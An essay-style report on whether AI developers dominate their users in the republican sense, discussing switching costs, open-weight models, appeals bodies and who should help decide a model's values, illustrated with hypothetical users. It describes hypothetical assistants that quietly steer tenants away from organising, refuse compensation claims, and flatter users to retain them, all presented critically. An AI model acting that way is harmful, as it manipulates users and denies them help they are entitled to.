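Leaving a chat assistant is easier than leaving a social network in one important way. Someone who quits a social network loses touch with the people who stay, but Maria can switch assistants and still send her letter to a landlord. ChatGPT's popularity therefore doesn't make it harder for any one user to leave.

Maria would find it hard to switch because of what she has built up over two years. Her assistant has stored notes about how her office works, and she has tested instructions for each kind of letter and learned which mistakes to look for. Suppose it would take her 30 hours to reach the same point with a rival. If an update made her current assistant slightly worse, adding ten minutes to her work each week, she would need 180 weeks, or nearly three and a half years, to make up the time she spent switching. A developer could therefore impose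 a loss of that size on her without giving her a good reason to leave. The longer it would take her to switch, the less competition protects her from bad treatment. It would still protect her if the developer openly did something much worse, since the prospect of 30 hours' work wouldn't keep anyone with an assistant known to invent eviction deadlines.

How hard Maria expects switching to be also matters. *A Republican Perspective on Digital Domination* (Hoeksema, 2025) discusses McCammon's view that one person dominates another only if a refusal to cooperate would leave the second so much worse off that the first can expect to get their way. A sweetshop assistant who won't serve someone has no such power, but a drug dealer may have it over an addict. Hoeksema points out that this power depends on how much worse off the second person expects to be. If Maria wrongly believes that switching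 would take months, she will put up with just as much as if it were true.

Exit is also an awkward response to small wrongs. Hoeksema takes up the idea of *micro-domination*, in which someone has many powers over another person that are each too minor to fight about but serious together. Orlando Lazar (not Seth Lazar) gives the example of a boss who can decide what an employee wears, whether she stays late and which projects she gets. Resigning over any one of these would seem excessive, so she never resigns. Users could stay with an assistant that is a little too ready to recommend settling with the landlord for the same reason.

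People may also switch between services without knowing much about them. Hoeksema cites a 2021 study by Pinar Akman of consumers in several countries, most of whom used more than one online platform and switched between them. Yet a majority didn't know how companies such as Google and Facebook operated and made their money. Even taking those business models into account, only 7 per cent of those surveyed would rather pay for a search engine, and 10 per cent for a social network, than use a free one. These figures are five years old and aren't about AI assistants, but they do show that many customers can switch services without being as informed as Taylor's argument needs them to be.

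Maria may not be able to choose which assistant she uses. If her employer pays for it and requires staff to use it, she can stop using it only by persuading her managers to switch or finding another job. The employer can still switch, and a tenants' charity would have good reason to if it found that the assistant favoured landlords. Someone using the same assistant at a letting agency might find her managers less concerned.

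As Steingrüber and Baum recognise, having several assistants to choose from isn't enough if they all have the same values. If every leading model refused to draft complaints against landlords, switching wouldn't help Maria. But similarity can also help her, because if assistants usually agree about eviction deadlines, anyone who compares them will notice when one starts giving a different date. Maria could put each deadline question to a second company's assistant. At two minutes for each of 100 clients a year, this would take her 200 minutes, compared with the 30 hours she would need to switch. It wouldn't catch an error that both models shared, and it would work less well for a slant in emphasis, which is harder to compare than a date.

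### A copy that the developer can't change

Some developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with a suitable computer can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's help. The developer can release a new version but can't alter the copies people have already downloaded.

This is the kind of protection that Pettit asks for and a written promise fails to provide. If the developer turned its models against tenants, Maria's stored copy would answer as it did the day before. Its values would still be ones that someone else had chosen, perhaps with a slant that nobody had noticed. But the developer would be more like an author whose book is already on Maria's shelf. The people who tried to build their own versions of GPT-4o when OpenAI withdrew it had no such copy.

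How far this lets Maria escape the developer's control depends partly on her computer's memory. Each weight commonly takes up two bytes, which people can compress to half a byte with some loss of quality. A compressed model with 8 billion weights needs about 4 gigabytes, which many laptops can spare. One with 70 billion needs about 35 gigabytes, and one with a trillion needs about 500, far more than any ordinary office computer has. So Maria could mostly run only the smaller, weaker models at her desk. The best open models have also tended to lag behind the best closed ones, though she only needs one that gets eviction law right. The developer can't make her copy worse, but it can't correct it either, so when Parliament changes the law, Maria will have to supply the new rules herself or download a newer model.

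She could instead pay a hosting company to run a large open model for her. That company could then add hidden instructions or quietly substitute a cheaper model, so she would have replaced one possible dominator with another. But she could leave it more easily, because other companies could offer exactly the same model. This is closer to Taylor's competitive market than a choice between rival closed assistants is.

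### Three users

Switching is so much harder for some users than for others that a single answer for all of them would be misleading. Two hypothetical users illustrate the difference. Sam uses an assistant for recipes and film recommendations. Daniel can't speak, so he selects a few words with his eyes and an assistant turns them into full sentences. Over several years it has adapted to his phrasing, his sense of humour and the people he talks to. The philosopher Tom O'Shea, whose work Hoeksema also draws on, developed the idea of micro-domination to describe the lives of many disabled people, who depend on other people's will in one small matter after another.

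| | Sam | Maria | Daniel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Recipes and films | Letters and legal deadlines | Most of his conversation |
| Cost of leaving | A few minutes | About 30 hours, and perhaps her employer's consent | Weeks of limited speech while a new system adapts |
| Chance of catching a hidden change | Low, but little is at stake | Good for dates if she checks, poor for emphasis | He sees each sentence, but correcting it is slow |
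| Dependence on the developer | Slight | Moderate | Severe |

Being able to switch models gives Sam nearly all the protection he needs. It protects Maria fairly well against changes she can see, but against hidden ones only as far as she can check the answers. It is almost useless to Daniel, because he would have to arrange the switch, and explain why he wanted it, through the assistant he was trying to leave. He also relies on that assistant to speak to other people, which is one of the clearest examples of a basic liberty. He can't count on other customers to protect him either, because a change that ruined his conversations might go unnoticed by everyone who uses the same model for recipes. A good enough open-weight model stored on his own device would help him more than having a dozen rival companies to choose from.

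### Can a market dominate people by itself?

Hoeksema thinks that treating leaving a developer as escaping its power, as this report has so far, misses much of what is wrong with the digital economy. Nineteenth-century labour republicans, as the political theorist Alex Gourevitch interprets them, pointed out that a worker could leave any particular employer but had to work for some employer, because employers owned everything he needed to make a living. Such a worker may assent to his job without really consenting to it.

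Hoeksema finds a similar structure behind digital platforms. Investors will wait for profits while a platform grows large enough to dominate its market. A few companies end up with most of the data, expertise and computing power, including what others would need to develop AI. Governments come to rely on them too, as European ones did on Google and Apple for Covid contact-tracing apps. People who leave one platform generally join another that works in much the same way. Hoeksema therefore doubts that better exit rights are enough, and favours changing who owns and governs the technology, for example through publicly or communally owned alternatives.

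Suppose ten companies offer AI assistants, switching is easy, and none of them has any particular power over Maria. Each company discovers that flattery keeps customers, so all ten make their assistants flatter users. Maria can't escape the flattery by switching. Hoeksema's approach explains why this should worry us even though no single company could have brought it about.

But it is unclear whose will Maria is under, because Pettit's dominator has to be an agent, and none of these ten companies decided what the market as a whole would do. Lovett imagines an island where a few masters own many slaves, until the masters repent and sail away. The people they leave behind may still be hungry, but nobody dominates them. Similarly, if all ten AI companies closed tomorrow, Maria's work would take longer, but nobody would be dominating her.

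Gädeke's work suggests a reply. A slave who escapes his master is still vulnerable, even when nobody in particular has power over him, because law and custom expose him to anyone who wants to seize him. This argument is convincing for slavery, and for racism and sexism, which are Gädeke's main concern. It is less convincing for chatbot users, since no law or custom marks Maria as someone companies may treat as they like.

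Pettit accepts that social structures matter, but he thinks they matter because they give particular agents power over others. Hoeksema doesn't choose between this view and Gädeke's, because he thinks both give us reason to change the structures. The choice does matter for the argument about Maria, because step 5 is the claim that the developer dominates her. A market full of flattering models may be bad for her, and her government may have good reason to step in, but that doesn't yet mean that any of the ten companies dominates her. That would change if they began to act together, or if the cost of training new models drove most of them out and left Maria with one that could safely ignore her leaving.

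## Would a right to contest changes end the domination?

People who can't easily leave a company can still complain about it. Step 4 of the argument about Maria assumes that complaints wouldn't restrain the developer any more than the threat of losing her business does. If she could challenge a change to the model and had a real chance of getting it reversed, she would no longer depend entirely on the developer's goodwill.

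Suppose the heating fails in a block of flats and several tenants ask Maria for help. Last month her assistant would have suggested that they form a tenants' association and complain together. The developer has since changed the model without announcing it, and the assistant now advises each tenant to write to the landlord separately. If Maria mentions an association, it dwells on the danger of souring relations with him. This interferes with the tenants' choice by misrepresenting one of their options, and Pettit counts associating with other people among the basic liberties. Maria can't tell whether the developer meant well. Its staff may have seen the old model encourage unlawful rent strikes and gone too far in correcting it, or its chief executive may own a lot of flats and have wanted to discourage tenants from organising.

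### What a challenge has to achieve

In his 1997 book, Pettit held that people can contest a decision only if they have a *basis* for challenging it, a *channel* for raising the challenge and a *forum* that will hear it. People have a basis when the decision-maker has given reasons that others can examine and dispute. The tenants have none if they never learn of the change, or if the developer says only that it has "improved the user experience". The channel must be open to everyone affected, and a complaints form for subscribers would exclude those of Maria's clients who have never used the assistant. The forum must give objections what Pettit calls "a proper hearing" (quoted in Ugur Aytac's 2022 paper *Digital Domination: Social Media and Contestatory Democracy*). The staff who made the change would be a poor forum because they would be judging their own work.

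A developer could let users contest a change, listen to their objections and still go ahead with it. For this kind of reason, Pettit asked in *On the People's Terms* (2012) that citizens control power as well as influence it. As Aytac explains the difference, power under democratic control follows norms and interests that could plausibly be the citizens' own.

Control is *individualised* when everyone shares in it equally. Tenants wouldn't have an equal share if the developer reversed a change for a letting agency with 5,000 accounts but not for 5,000 tenants who complained one at a time. Control is *unconditioned* when it doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to let people have it. The tenants' control would depend on the developer's willingness if the developer could close its complaints office as soon as the complaints became a nuisance. Control is *efficacious* when it is strong enough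 to determine what happens. A panel that can only make recommendations doesn't give tenants that much control, and neither does one that takes eighteen months to reverse a change, because by then they will have spent a winter without heating.

A decision passes Pettit's tough-luck test, illustrated earlier by the neighbour of the new prison, if the people who lose have good reason to think that the system would have produced it without any ill will or indifference towards them. Suppose an independent panel hears from tenants and landlords, finds that the old model did encourage unlawful rent strikes, and allows the developer to add a warning about them. The chief executive is delighted because he dislikes tenants' associations, but the decision still passes, since the panel would have reached it whatever he felt. It would pass even if the tenants wrongly believed that he had fixed the result,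 and they could keep campaigning against the decision.

The same warning would fail if he had ordered it by memo. The reasons for it might be just as good, but the tenants would have no grounds for thinking the outcome depended on those reasons and not on him.

Pettit wrote this test for states. For relations between companies and consumers, he mainly wants laws that reduce the imbalance of power, including laws that help people protect themselves by suing or going on strike. He compares such laws to antibodies, which make someone immune just by being in the blood. A well-enforced ban on misleading tenants about their right to organise could likewise protect them from this particular change without their having to object. But no legislature can list every slant in advance, and the vaguer the law, the more it matters who can challenge the developer's interpretation of it.

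### From a feedback button to a trust

How much a right to contest changes would help users depends on which kinds of challenge it allows. The table lists the main arrangements, roughly in order of how much they would constrain the developer.

| Arrangement | Who can start a challenge? | Who decides? | Can the developer overrule it or abolish the channel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback buttons | Any user | The developer | Yes |
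| Published specification and change log | Anyone who reads them | The developer | Yes, unless a law requires publication |
| Public consultation | The developer | The developer | Yes |
| Company trust or board | Trustees or directors | Trustees or directors | Its shareholders may be able to |
| Outside auditor or embedded evaluator | The auditor or evaluator | Usually the developer | Yes, if the arrangement is voluntary |
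| Binding appeal to an independent body | Affected people or groups | The independent body | No, if a law created the body |
| Court | Anyone with a legal claim | A judge | No, though it can appeal or lobby to change the law |

If Maria notices anything wrong, she can press the thumbs-down button. The developer will learn that someone disliked an answer, but not that tenants have lost an option. It may also just pool her rating with everyone else's, so if 1,000 tenants dislike the change and 100,000 other users like the assistant's calmer tone, the change will look like a success. Ratings can influence a model, as they did when OpenAI trained the flattering GPT-4o, but the developer can use them without considering any user's argument.

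A published specification with a log of changes would give the tenants something to argue about. A developer that had to write "The assistant no longer suggests tenants' associations" might hesitate to make the change. Pettit calls the process behind this the "acceptability game". In Aytac's account, people who repeatedly have to settle disputes with each other learn to offer reasons that the others can be expected to find relevant. Norms develop from this, and proposals that violate them are no longer considered. The same process could influence a developer, provided that its log was complete. xAI's hand-updated record of Grok's prompts seems to have been incomplete.

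In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, the political scientist Allison Stanger (2026) wants operators to be able to prove what their machines are running without seeing what users do on them. Her example is Apple's Private Cloud Compute. Before an Apple device sends a request to one of its servers, the device checks that the server is running software that Apple has published for outsiders to inspect. A similar check could show Maria that nobody had secretly added an instruction to her assistant overnight. She would still have to test the model's answers to find out whether the model itself favoured landlords.

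Two developers have consulted the public about their models' values. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about a thousand Americans to propose principles for a model and vote on each other's suggestions. Anthropic named the method Collective Constitutional AI and trained an experimental model on the results. In 2025, in a project it calls collective alignment, OpenAI compared its Model Spec with the views of about a thousand people from several countries and made some changes to it as a result. Both companies decided when to ask, what to ask and which answers to use, so tenants who disliked this month's change couldn't have called for a consultation about it.

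A vote can also leave a company freer than it seems to. Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, explains how majority votes on connected questions can contradict each other. Suppose a consultation asks whether the assistant should suggest options that the user hasn't mentioned, and whether it should treat a tenants' association as an ordinary option. People who answer yes to both should want it to suggest an association, and suppose nobody else does.

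| | Volunteer unmentioned options? | Treat associations as ordinary? | Volunteer associations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Ann, Ben and Cara each hold consistent views, but their majority votes are inconsistent with one another. The developer can follow either the votes on the two principles or the vote on associations and still claim to have done what the public wanted.

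Stanger describes a consultation in Taiwan with more force behind it. In 2024, as investment scams using faked videos spread online, the government recruited 447 people through a text-message lottery to discuss what platforms should do. Many initially favoured compulsory transparency about algorithms, but support fell by 27.5 percentage points after they weighed the drawbacks. Nearly nine in ten backed making platforms detect and label AI-generated content. Within months, Taiwan passed a law making platforms responsible for fraudulent advertisements. Like Anthropic's participants, Taiwan's had no power to bind anyone, but the government that consulted them could bind the platforms, and the platforms couldn't cancel the consultation.

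Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, is similarly doubtful about consultation that depends on a developer's willingness, in this case about AI used in areas such as health care. Making a system easier to explain, or voluntarily inviting people to help design it, doesn't stop its developers from dominating them. The developers still make the decisions, and the surrounding economic and legal arrangements make those decisions hard to challenge.

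A company can also divide power within itself. Anthropic has a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose directors. If the trustees learned that a developer was steering tenants away from organising, they could replace the directors who had allowed it. But the tenants would have no right to bring a complaint to the trustees. And as Anthropic described its trust in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Appointing admirable trustees wouldn't solve this. Pettit argues that a ruler who is benevolent out of settled virtue, and not because it happens to suit him, still dominates his subjects, because even a virtuous person can become corrupt or give in to weakness.

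### What outside reviewers look for in 2026

An auditor who tests the model, or an evaluator inside the company who sees its unreleased models, might discover the change before any tenant does. This is a great advantage over a feedback button or a consultation, but it helps the tenants only if the reviewer has reason to look at housing advice.

American oversight has concentrated on dangerous capabilities. Stanger reports that on 2 June 2026 President Trump set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' early access to models that the National Security Agency designates. The testing process is classified. In August officials privately shared the detailed rules, which they will not publish, with a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In July Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body modelled on the self-regulatory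 body that American financial firms fund. It would test models' cyber, biological and deception capabilities before release, and models would eventually have to pass to be used in the United States. Stanger thinks this is far better than improvising, but she points out that the public could still have no voice even if a model passed every such test.

Testing for deception might catch a model that lies about eviction deadlines. It is less likely to catch one that gives true but one-sided advice about tenants' associations, which would not be considered a national security risk. These tests also take place before release, and a developer can edit the system prompt soon afterward.

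European law comes closer to covering Maria's case. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A regulator could argue that the ban covers steering tenants with no heating away from an association. The developer would reply that it had only made its assistant more cautious, and it might well win unless someone found an instruction that revealed the developer's purpose.

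A reviewer who does examine a model's values may not be on the users' side. According to Stanger, China's internet regulator reviews models before they reach the public and negotiates the real terms in private with a few large companies. A government that disliked tenants' associations could use this kind of review to demand the change that Maria wants to challenge.

The second half of step 4 is therefore close to true for a slant like this one, at least in the United States. Nobody has the job of checking what the model tells tenants about organising, though several people may be checking whether the model helps with biological weapons.

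### A body that could reverse the change

Suppose instead that the law had set up an independent appeals body. A tenants' union could bring it suspicions on behalf of people who had noticed nothing. The body could make the developer hand over both versions of the model and put the same 1,000 questions about shared housing problems to each. If the old version suggested an association in 600 answers and the new one in 30, the union would have a basis for its challenge, whatever the developer had left out of its log. The developer would then have to explain the change. If it produced evidence about unlawful rent strikes, the body might allow a warning about such strikes and order the developer to restore the other advice. The tenants wouldn't get everything they wanted, but they would have good reason to call that tough luck.

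A developer would find a court even harder to ignore. But a judge can only decide whether the developer broke a law, and someone has to identify that law and pay a lawyer to argue the case. A tenant who never heard about associations might also struggle to show what she had lost. Courts would probably help tenants more by hearing appeals from the specialist body than by replacing it.

### Appeals against social media companies

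Social media companies have more experience with appeals than AI developers do. Aytac argues that these companies dominate people as citizens, because protest and public debate now depend heavily on platforms whose owners can remove a post or make it hard to find. He calls a private company's power over the choices people make as citizens *quasi-public* domination. In 2020, for example, Twitter suspended the account of Lawyers for Civil Rights, a Boston organisation, after it posted support for Black Lives Matter. Pettit thinks the state should protect people from domination by private parties. Aytac thinks platforms are a harder case, because they affect the debate through which citizens control the state.

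Someone could object that platforms have given people far more ways to speak than they had before. Aytac replies that a loan also gives the borrower new options, but the lender may still dominate her once she has taken it. Likewise, an assistant's developer may still dominate tenants who first learned from the assistant that they could form an association.

Aytac's argument fits the change to Maria's assistant fairly well in one respect, since tenants form associations to contest their landlords' power and can also use them to pressure politicians. It fits less well in another, because it relies on how hard it is to leave a platform that everyone else uses, and an assistant is usually easier to leave.

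Facebook set up an Oversight Board in 2020 to hear appeals about posts. The company promised to obey the Board's rulings on particular posts, though not its recommendations about policy. Aytac says the Board, like the buttons for flagging posts, fails Pettit's requirement that control be unconditioned, because it still depends on the goodwill of the company's executives.

He was writing in 2022, and later events support him. Stanger calls the Board the most serious experiment in self-regulation by any platform, with funding that eventually passed $200 million. Yet in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking and rewrote the platform's rules on speech without consulting or warning the Board. Stanger concludes that a company that sets up its own overseer also controls the overseer's remit and lifespan. A record of obeying rulings can therefore be misleading, because Meta could have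 followed every ruling on a post and still rewritten the rules that the Board would apply in the next one.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives people a right of appeal that Meta can't withdraw. If a platform removes someone's post, makes it less visible or suspends her account, it must tell her why. She can complain to the platform for free, take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, or go to court. But the independent body's decision doesn't bind the platform. The Oversight Board's decisions do bind Meta, but only because Meta agreed to be bound. The tenants would need an appeal that the developer couldn't withdraw and whose outcome it had to follow. Neither scheme currently covers them, because both deal with users' posts and accounts, not with an assistant's private advice.

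Extending the law to assistants wouldn't be simple. Aytac notes that legal terms such as "hate speech" are vague enough to leave platforms much discretion, and that a platform facing penalties for removing too little may remove too much. If a law required "balanced" housing advice, the developer would likewise be the first to interpret "balanced", and it might stop its assistant from answering housing questions at all if it feared a fine. Technology companies also move faster than regulators, so Aytac hopes for more from social movements and non-profit alternatives than republicans usually do.

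### Rights that the developer grants

Aytac's complaint about the Oversight Board applies to any channel that a developer opens by choice and can close again. Pettit recounts a much older case of the same complaint. In 1766 the British Parliament responded to American protests by repealing the Stamp Act, which had taxed the colonists, but in the Declaratory Act it claimed "full power and authority" to make laws that bound them. The colonists were still enraged, because Parliament insisted that it could tax them again. OpenAI made a similar concession to GPT-4o's admirers in August 2025, when it brought the model back and said it would decide later how long to keep it.

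This is a good objection to rights that the developer can take back, but it doesn't show that a right is worthless because the developer granted it. Pettit mentions the slave contract, rare even in ancient Rome, by which a foreigner might more or less voluntarily become a slave in order to live there. Agreeing to the contract didn't make him free, because his master now had power over him. If the way a relationship began can't excuse domination, the fact that the developer chose to grant a right shouldn't count against that right either. Whether someone is dominated depends on who has the power afterwards. A developer could sign a ten-year contract that let a tenants' union take any change in housing advice to an arbitrator, and a court would enforce it. The developer couldn't change that advice at will for most of those ten years, though the tenants would have reason to worry again by year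 nine, when the contract was close to expiring.

Developers could close some channels for contesting changes, but doing so would be embarrassing or expensive, and Pettit thinks that can be enough protection. Zuckerberg's treatment of the Oversight Board suggests that AI users shouldn't rely on this protection.

### Who checks the reviewer?

An appeals body that could order changes to a model would acquire some of the developer's power. If a minister who sided with landlords appointed its members, tenants might be worse off, since they can at least try to leave a developer. Pettit answers a similar worry about citizens who restrain their government by saying that they have shared plans for voting and protesting but none for persecuting anyone. That answer doesn't help here, because an appeals body can make new plans.

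The reviewing body's powers would therefore have to be narrow. The law might allow it to act only on a complaint, require it to publish its reasons, let it reverse changes but not write its own, and allow a court to overturn its decisions. The developer could then no longer count on steering tenants away from organising, and the body couldn't simply order the model to steer them away either. The body would still have some power. For example, it could leave tenants with the wrong deadline by reversing a correction about eviction law, so the developer would need to be able to restore urgent corrections while a court considered them.

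Pettit also argues that officials who have no real choice about what to impose don't dominate people, as when a judge says that the law requires a particular sentence. Clear rules could put the reviewers in a similar position. But Pettit adds that the state can dominate people even when none of its officials does, so citizens would still need to control the law that the reviewers applied.

The case for an appeals body doesn't depend on its members having better values than the developer's staff. Critics of judicial review, including Jeremy Waldron, have tended to accuse its supporters of thinking that judges know best. Hickey's *Legitimacy—not Justice—and the Case for Judicial Review* questions this accusation and draws partly on republican ideas about what makes a state's authority legitimate. An appeals body could have a similar defence. Its members might know less about AI than the developer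 and would make some mistakes, but tenants would no longer have to live with whatever the developer preferred.

Reviewers also need money and equipment that don't come from the companies they review. Stanger once thought universities could govern AI, but changed her mind because leading universities increasingly depend on developers for computing power and research credits. She now prefers civil society, especially public libraries, and imagines each library running a small AI system under a charter that expires unless the library's local board renews it. An appeals body could also expire unless renewed, but whoever decided on its renewal would then have power over it.

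Replacing the reviewers with software wouldn't solve the problem either. Pettit considers a state run by a robot that has no will of its own and is designed to do whatever citizens might wish. He doubts that the robot could keep up with changes in technology or in people's sense of their own interests. Unless people could decide whether to keep the robot, he says, later generations would be subject to the will of those who introduced it.

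### One rule for a million tenants

Individual appeals work best against what Pettit calls *discriminatory* power, the power to treat like cases differently. If the developer suspended Maria's account because she had criticised the company, she could point to users who had acted as she did, apart from the criticism, and kept their accounts. States usually guard against this power through the rule of law, under which officials consistently apply general, fairly stable rules. But a state that treats everyone alike may still be free to impose whatever general laws it wants, which Pettit calls *discretionary* power. A developer can likewise steer every tenant in the country away from organising without singling anyone out.

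Suppose a million tenants get the new advice, one in a thousand appeals, and all the appeals succeed. If each ruling covers only the person who appealed, the developer has to correct 1,000 answers and can leave the other 999,000 as they are. Most of those 999,000 tenants will never have known there was anything to appeal.

Tenants would do better if an appeal about one answer could become a challenge to the rule behind it. Pettit thinks individuals or groups who challenge a government in the courts, in the media or on the streets can act in the people's name, as long as others accept that they may. A union could act for tenants in the same way, if the body that heard its case could make the developer change the model for everyone.

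Even so, the tenants could only respond to what the developer had already done. They might get their old advice back, but if the old model had also been bad at explaining how to start an association, appealing a change wouldn't fix that. Pettit relies on elections as well as challenges to restrain a state's discretionary power, so that citizens help choose who makes the rules and don't have to wait for a bad one before acting.

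## Does being dominated give users a claim to help decide a model's values?

Citizens can vote out a government that makes bad laws, but nobody elects the people who choose a model's values. Step 6 of the argument about Maria is that, because the developer dominates her, she is entitled to a say in those values as well as protection.

A developer may have good reason to ask users what they think without owing them a say. Steingrüber and Baum discuss one such reason, Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that large groups can be very good at choosing between two answers. If each of 101 people is independently 55 per cent likely to be right, a majority of them will be right about 84 per cent of the time, and with 1,001 people this rises to over 99.9 per cent. But people who have all asked the same assistant don't judge independently, and if each person is only 45 per cent likely to be right,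 adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The theorem also applies to a panel of experts. And if votes don't produce better answers, it gives the developer no reason to hold them, whereas someone with a claim to a say has it even if experts would choose better.

### Who should take part?

Suppose the developer let people vote on what its assistant tells tenants about repairs. It could limit the vote to its users, but tenants who have never used the assistant may have more at stake than subscribers who only want recipes, and landlords would expect a vote too. Political philosophers call the question of who should get a vote the *boundary problem*. People can't solve it by voting, because they would first have to decide who could vote on it.

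Theuns (2021), in *Pluralist Democracy and Non-Ideal Democratic Legitimacy*, argues that giving each kind of decision its own electorate worsens the problem of deciding who gets a vote, and he also rejects a single global electorate. An electorate of users would have a further weakness, because the developer decides who gets an account. For example, the developer could give letting agents free subscriptions so that they outnumber the tenants.

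States have mostly avoided the problem by letting people vote where they live. In his chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), the political theorist Robert Goodin explains that this once made sense because neighbours dealt with each other more often than strangers did, over more matters and with more at stake, and so had good reason to make rules together. But he thinks living nearby was only ever a rough sign of these things and has become a poor one. Where people live is almost no guide to who relies on a chatbot, so deciding who gets a say in an AI model's values would need a different test.

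One proposal is to include everyone whom a decision affects. Nobody can tell in advance who that will be, because it depends on which option wins. Goodin concludes, in a passage quoted in Gray's *Two Complaints about Undemocratic Exclusion*, that we should give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere". Other philosophers would give people more influence the more a decision affects them, so that some would vote and others would only have to be consulted. Gray prefers this version but points out that somebody would still have to judge, case by case, how much influence a given effect justifies.

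Rousseau and Habermas belong to a tradition that starts from coercion instead. *A Proposed Solution to the Democratic Boundary Problem* (Miglino, 2021) describes this tradition as holding that people subject to a coercive rule should also be among its authors. This excludes a shopkeeper who merely loses trade when the council lets a rival open next door, but it can still include many people. Arash Abizadeh argues that border laws coerce foreigners by threatening to arrest and deport them, which would entitle them to a say in those laws. His critics reply that the police can't normally use force on someone who stays abroad.

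Ludvig Beckman, a political theorist, considers what it means to be subject to *de facto* authority. Roughly, a body has this authority when people generally treat its orders as binding, whether or not it has any right to give them. According to the University of Oslo's *Practical Philosophy Seminar*, Beckman's theory covers workplaces, social clubs, religious institutions and families as well as states. Even for states, a test based on being bound by rules could extend the vote widely. Goodin notes, for example, that states have traditionally claimed the right to prosecute anyone who forges their currency, anywhere in the world.

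Gray thinks philosophers who ask whom a decision affects or coerces pay too little attention to the power behind it. Suppose the United States plans a law that would let heavy pollution flow into Canada, and then drops the plan. No Canadian's health suffers, but the United States could still pass the law whenever it liked. Gray believes Canadians would have a complaint anyway, because another country can decide this without them. He therefore thinks that whether people should be included in a decision depends partly on who dominates them. He cites Ian Shapiro, who similarly thinks the right to take part in decisions should depend on power relations instead of citizenship. Step 6 needs a test like this, because nothing has happened to Maria either.

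The political theorist David Owen objects that giving people a vote isn't the right response to every kind of interference. Even Gray thinks that dominated people are owed enough rights and standing to make them secure, which may be less than a full vote. He reserves an equal vote for cases of *usurpation*, in which someone makes decisions on other people's behalf without involving them and relies on them to carry those decisions out. His example is a benevolent technocrat who follows every rule and serves everyone's interests perfectly. She dominates nobody but still makes decisions that belong to the people she serves.

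The developer doesn't clearly usurp Maria's decisions. It may use her ratings to train a model that advises other people, and in that sense it acts partly through her. But she can stop rating answers, and the developer doesn't commit her to anything. A trade union that signed an agreement in its members' names without asking them would usurp their decisions much more clearly. So a philosopher who defends domination as a reason for inclusion could still deny that it gives Maria a vote on the model's values.

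### Four people and one update

The tests disagree most about people to whom nothing has yet happened. Suppose the developer updates its assistant so that it refuses to help tenants claim compensation for missed repairs, and advises landlords to reject such claims. Four people stand in different relations to the update:

- Maria's office passes compensation claims to a solicitor, so her work goes on as before.
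- Priya asks for help with a claim and the assistant refuses. Other assistants refuse too, and her local advice centre has a six-month waiting list. She still uses the assistant for other questions about her tenancy.
- Grace has never used an assistant, but her landlord asked this one what to do about her claim and then rejected it.
- Leila does the same job as Maria but has accounts with three companies, and could move her work to another assistant in ten minutes.

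| Test | Maria | Priya | Grace | Leila |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected by this update | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Possibly affected by some update | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coerced by the developer | No | Arguably | No, though her landlord may coerce her | No |
| Under the developer's authority | No | No | No | No |
| Dominated by the developer | Yes, if steps 1 to 5 hold | Yes, if steps 1 to 5 hold | Only through her landlord | Only through changes she can't see |

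Maria has a claim under only two of these tests, and under one of them almost everyone does. If she is entitled to a say that most people are not, it must be because the developer dominates her.

Priya has the best case that the developer coerces her, because it has closed off something she needs and can't get elsewhere. Abizadeh's argument wouldn't help her, since the developer hasn't threatened her with anything. She has no claim on the authority test either, because a refusal isn't an order she could disobey. A developer does give orders in its rules about how people may use its product, and it can close the accounts of those who break them. Beckman's approach might therefore give users a say over those rules, while leaving the model's values to the developer.

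Grace's position is the most awkward for a defender of the domination test. The update has harmed her as much as anyone, and she can't protect herself by switching assistants, because she isn't the one using it. Yet it is her landlord who has direct power over her, and the developer can interfere with her only if the landlord does what the assistant suggests. If voting on the update were limited to users, her landlord could vote but she couldn't.

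### Can a company make anyone its inferior?

Kolodny thinks republicans misunderstand what is wrong with slavery and caste. He believes the main complaint is about *subordination*, or being another person's inferior. As Pettit describes this view, someone can be above another person by having power over them, having more power than they do over third parties, or enjoying more respect without deserving it. An executive who decides what a million people read about housing law has far more influence over third parties than Grace does, even though she never uses his product.

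For Kolodny, such an inequality becomes subordination only when it affects what the people involved do or feel. This can happen when the stronger person uses the power or welcomes having it, or when the weaker person fears its use or is grateful that it hasn't been used. None of this is true of Maria, who thinks of her assistant as office equipment and whom the people who run the company have never heard of. The users who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025 come closer to being subordinated. They saw Altman use his power, and any who felt grateful to him for bringing the model back were submitting to that power in one of the ways Kolodny lists.

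Kolodny thinks that only a human being can rank above a person, so it would be a category mistake to rank Maria below a company. But he thinks the state is still open to criticism, because it "is, when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". Citizens can complain that the officials who make the state's decisions stand above them, and by the same reasoning users can complain about a company's executives. This complaint works best where one person is plainly in charge, as when Musk promised to fix one of Grok's answers by morning. If a change results from several committees and a training run that nobody fully controlled, Maria may struggle to identify anyone who ranks above her.

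Even when people register an inequality, Kolodny thinks that other facts can *temper* it, making it harmless or less objectionable. It matters less if it is occasional, confined to one part of life, easy to escape or subject to egalitarian rules. Leila can escape almost at once, and Maria's reliance on the assistant is mostly confined to work. Little tempers the inequality for Daniel, who can't speak without his assistant. Kolodny contrasts tempered inequalities with the power of the state, which reaches into most of life and which people can hardly avoid.

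Pettit objects that Kolodny's theory makes subordination depend too much on attitudes. If it depends on how the powerful feel about their power and whether they use it, they can end it by having a better attitude. Torvald could stop subordinating Nora by regretting his legal power over her, although he would still have it. The weaker person could also end the subordination by being defiant, so she might deserve blame if she wasn't. An executive who never used his control over the model and sincerely wished he didn't have it would be subordinating nobody, but he could still have the assistant give Maria the wrong deadline tomorrow. The theory helps explain why people might resent having to plead with a particular man for a chatbot, but it is less good at explaining why Maria should worry about a power she has never noticed.

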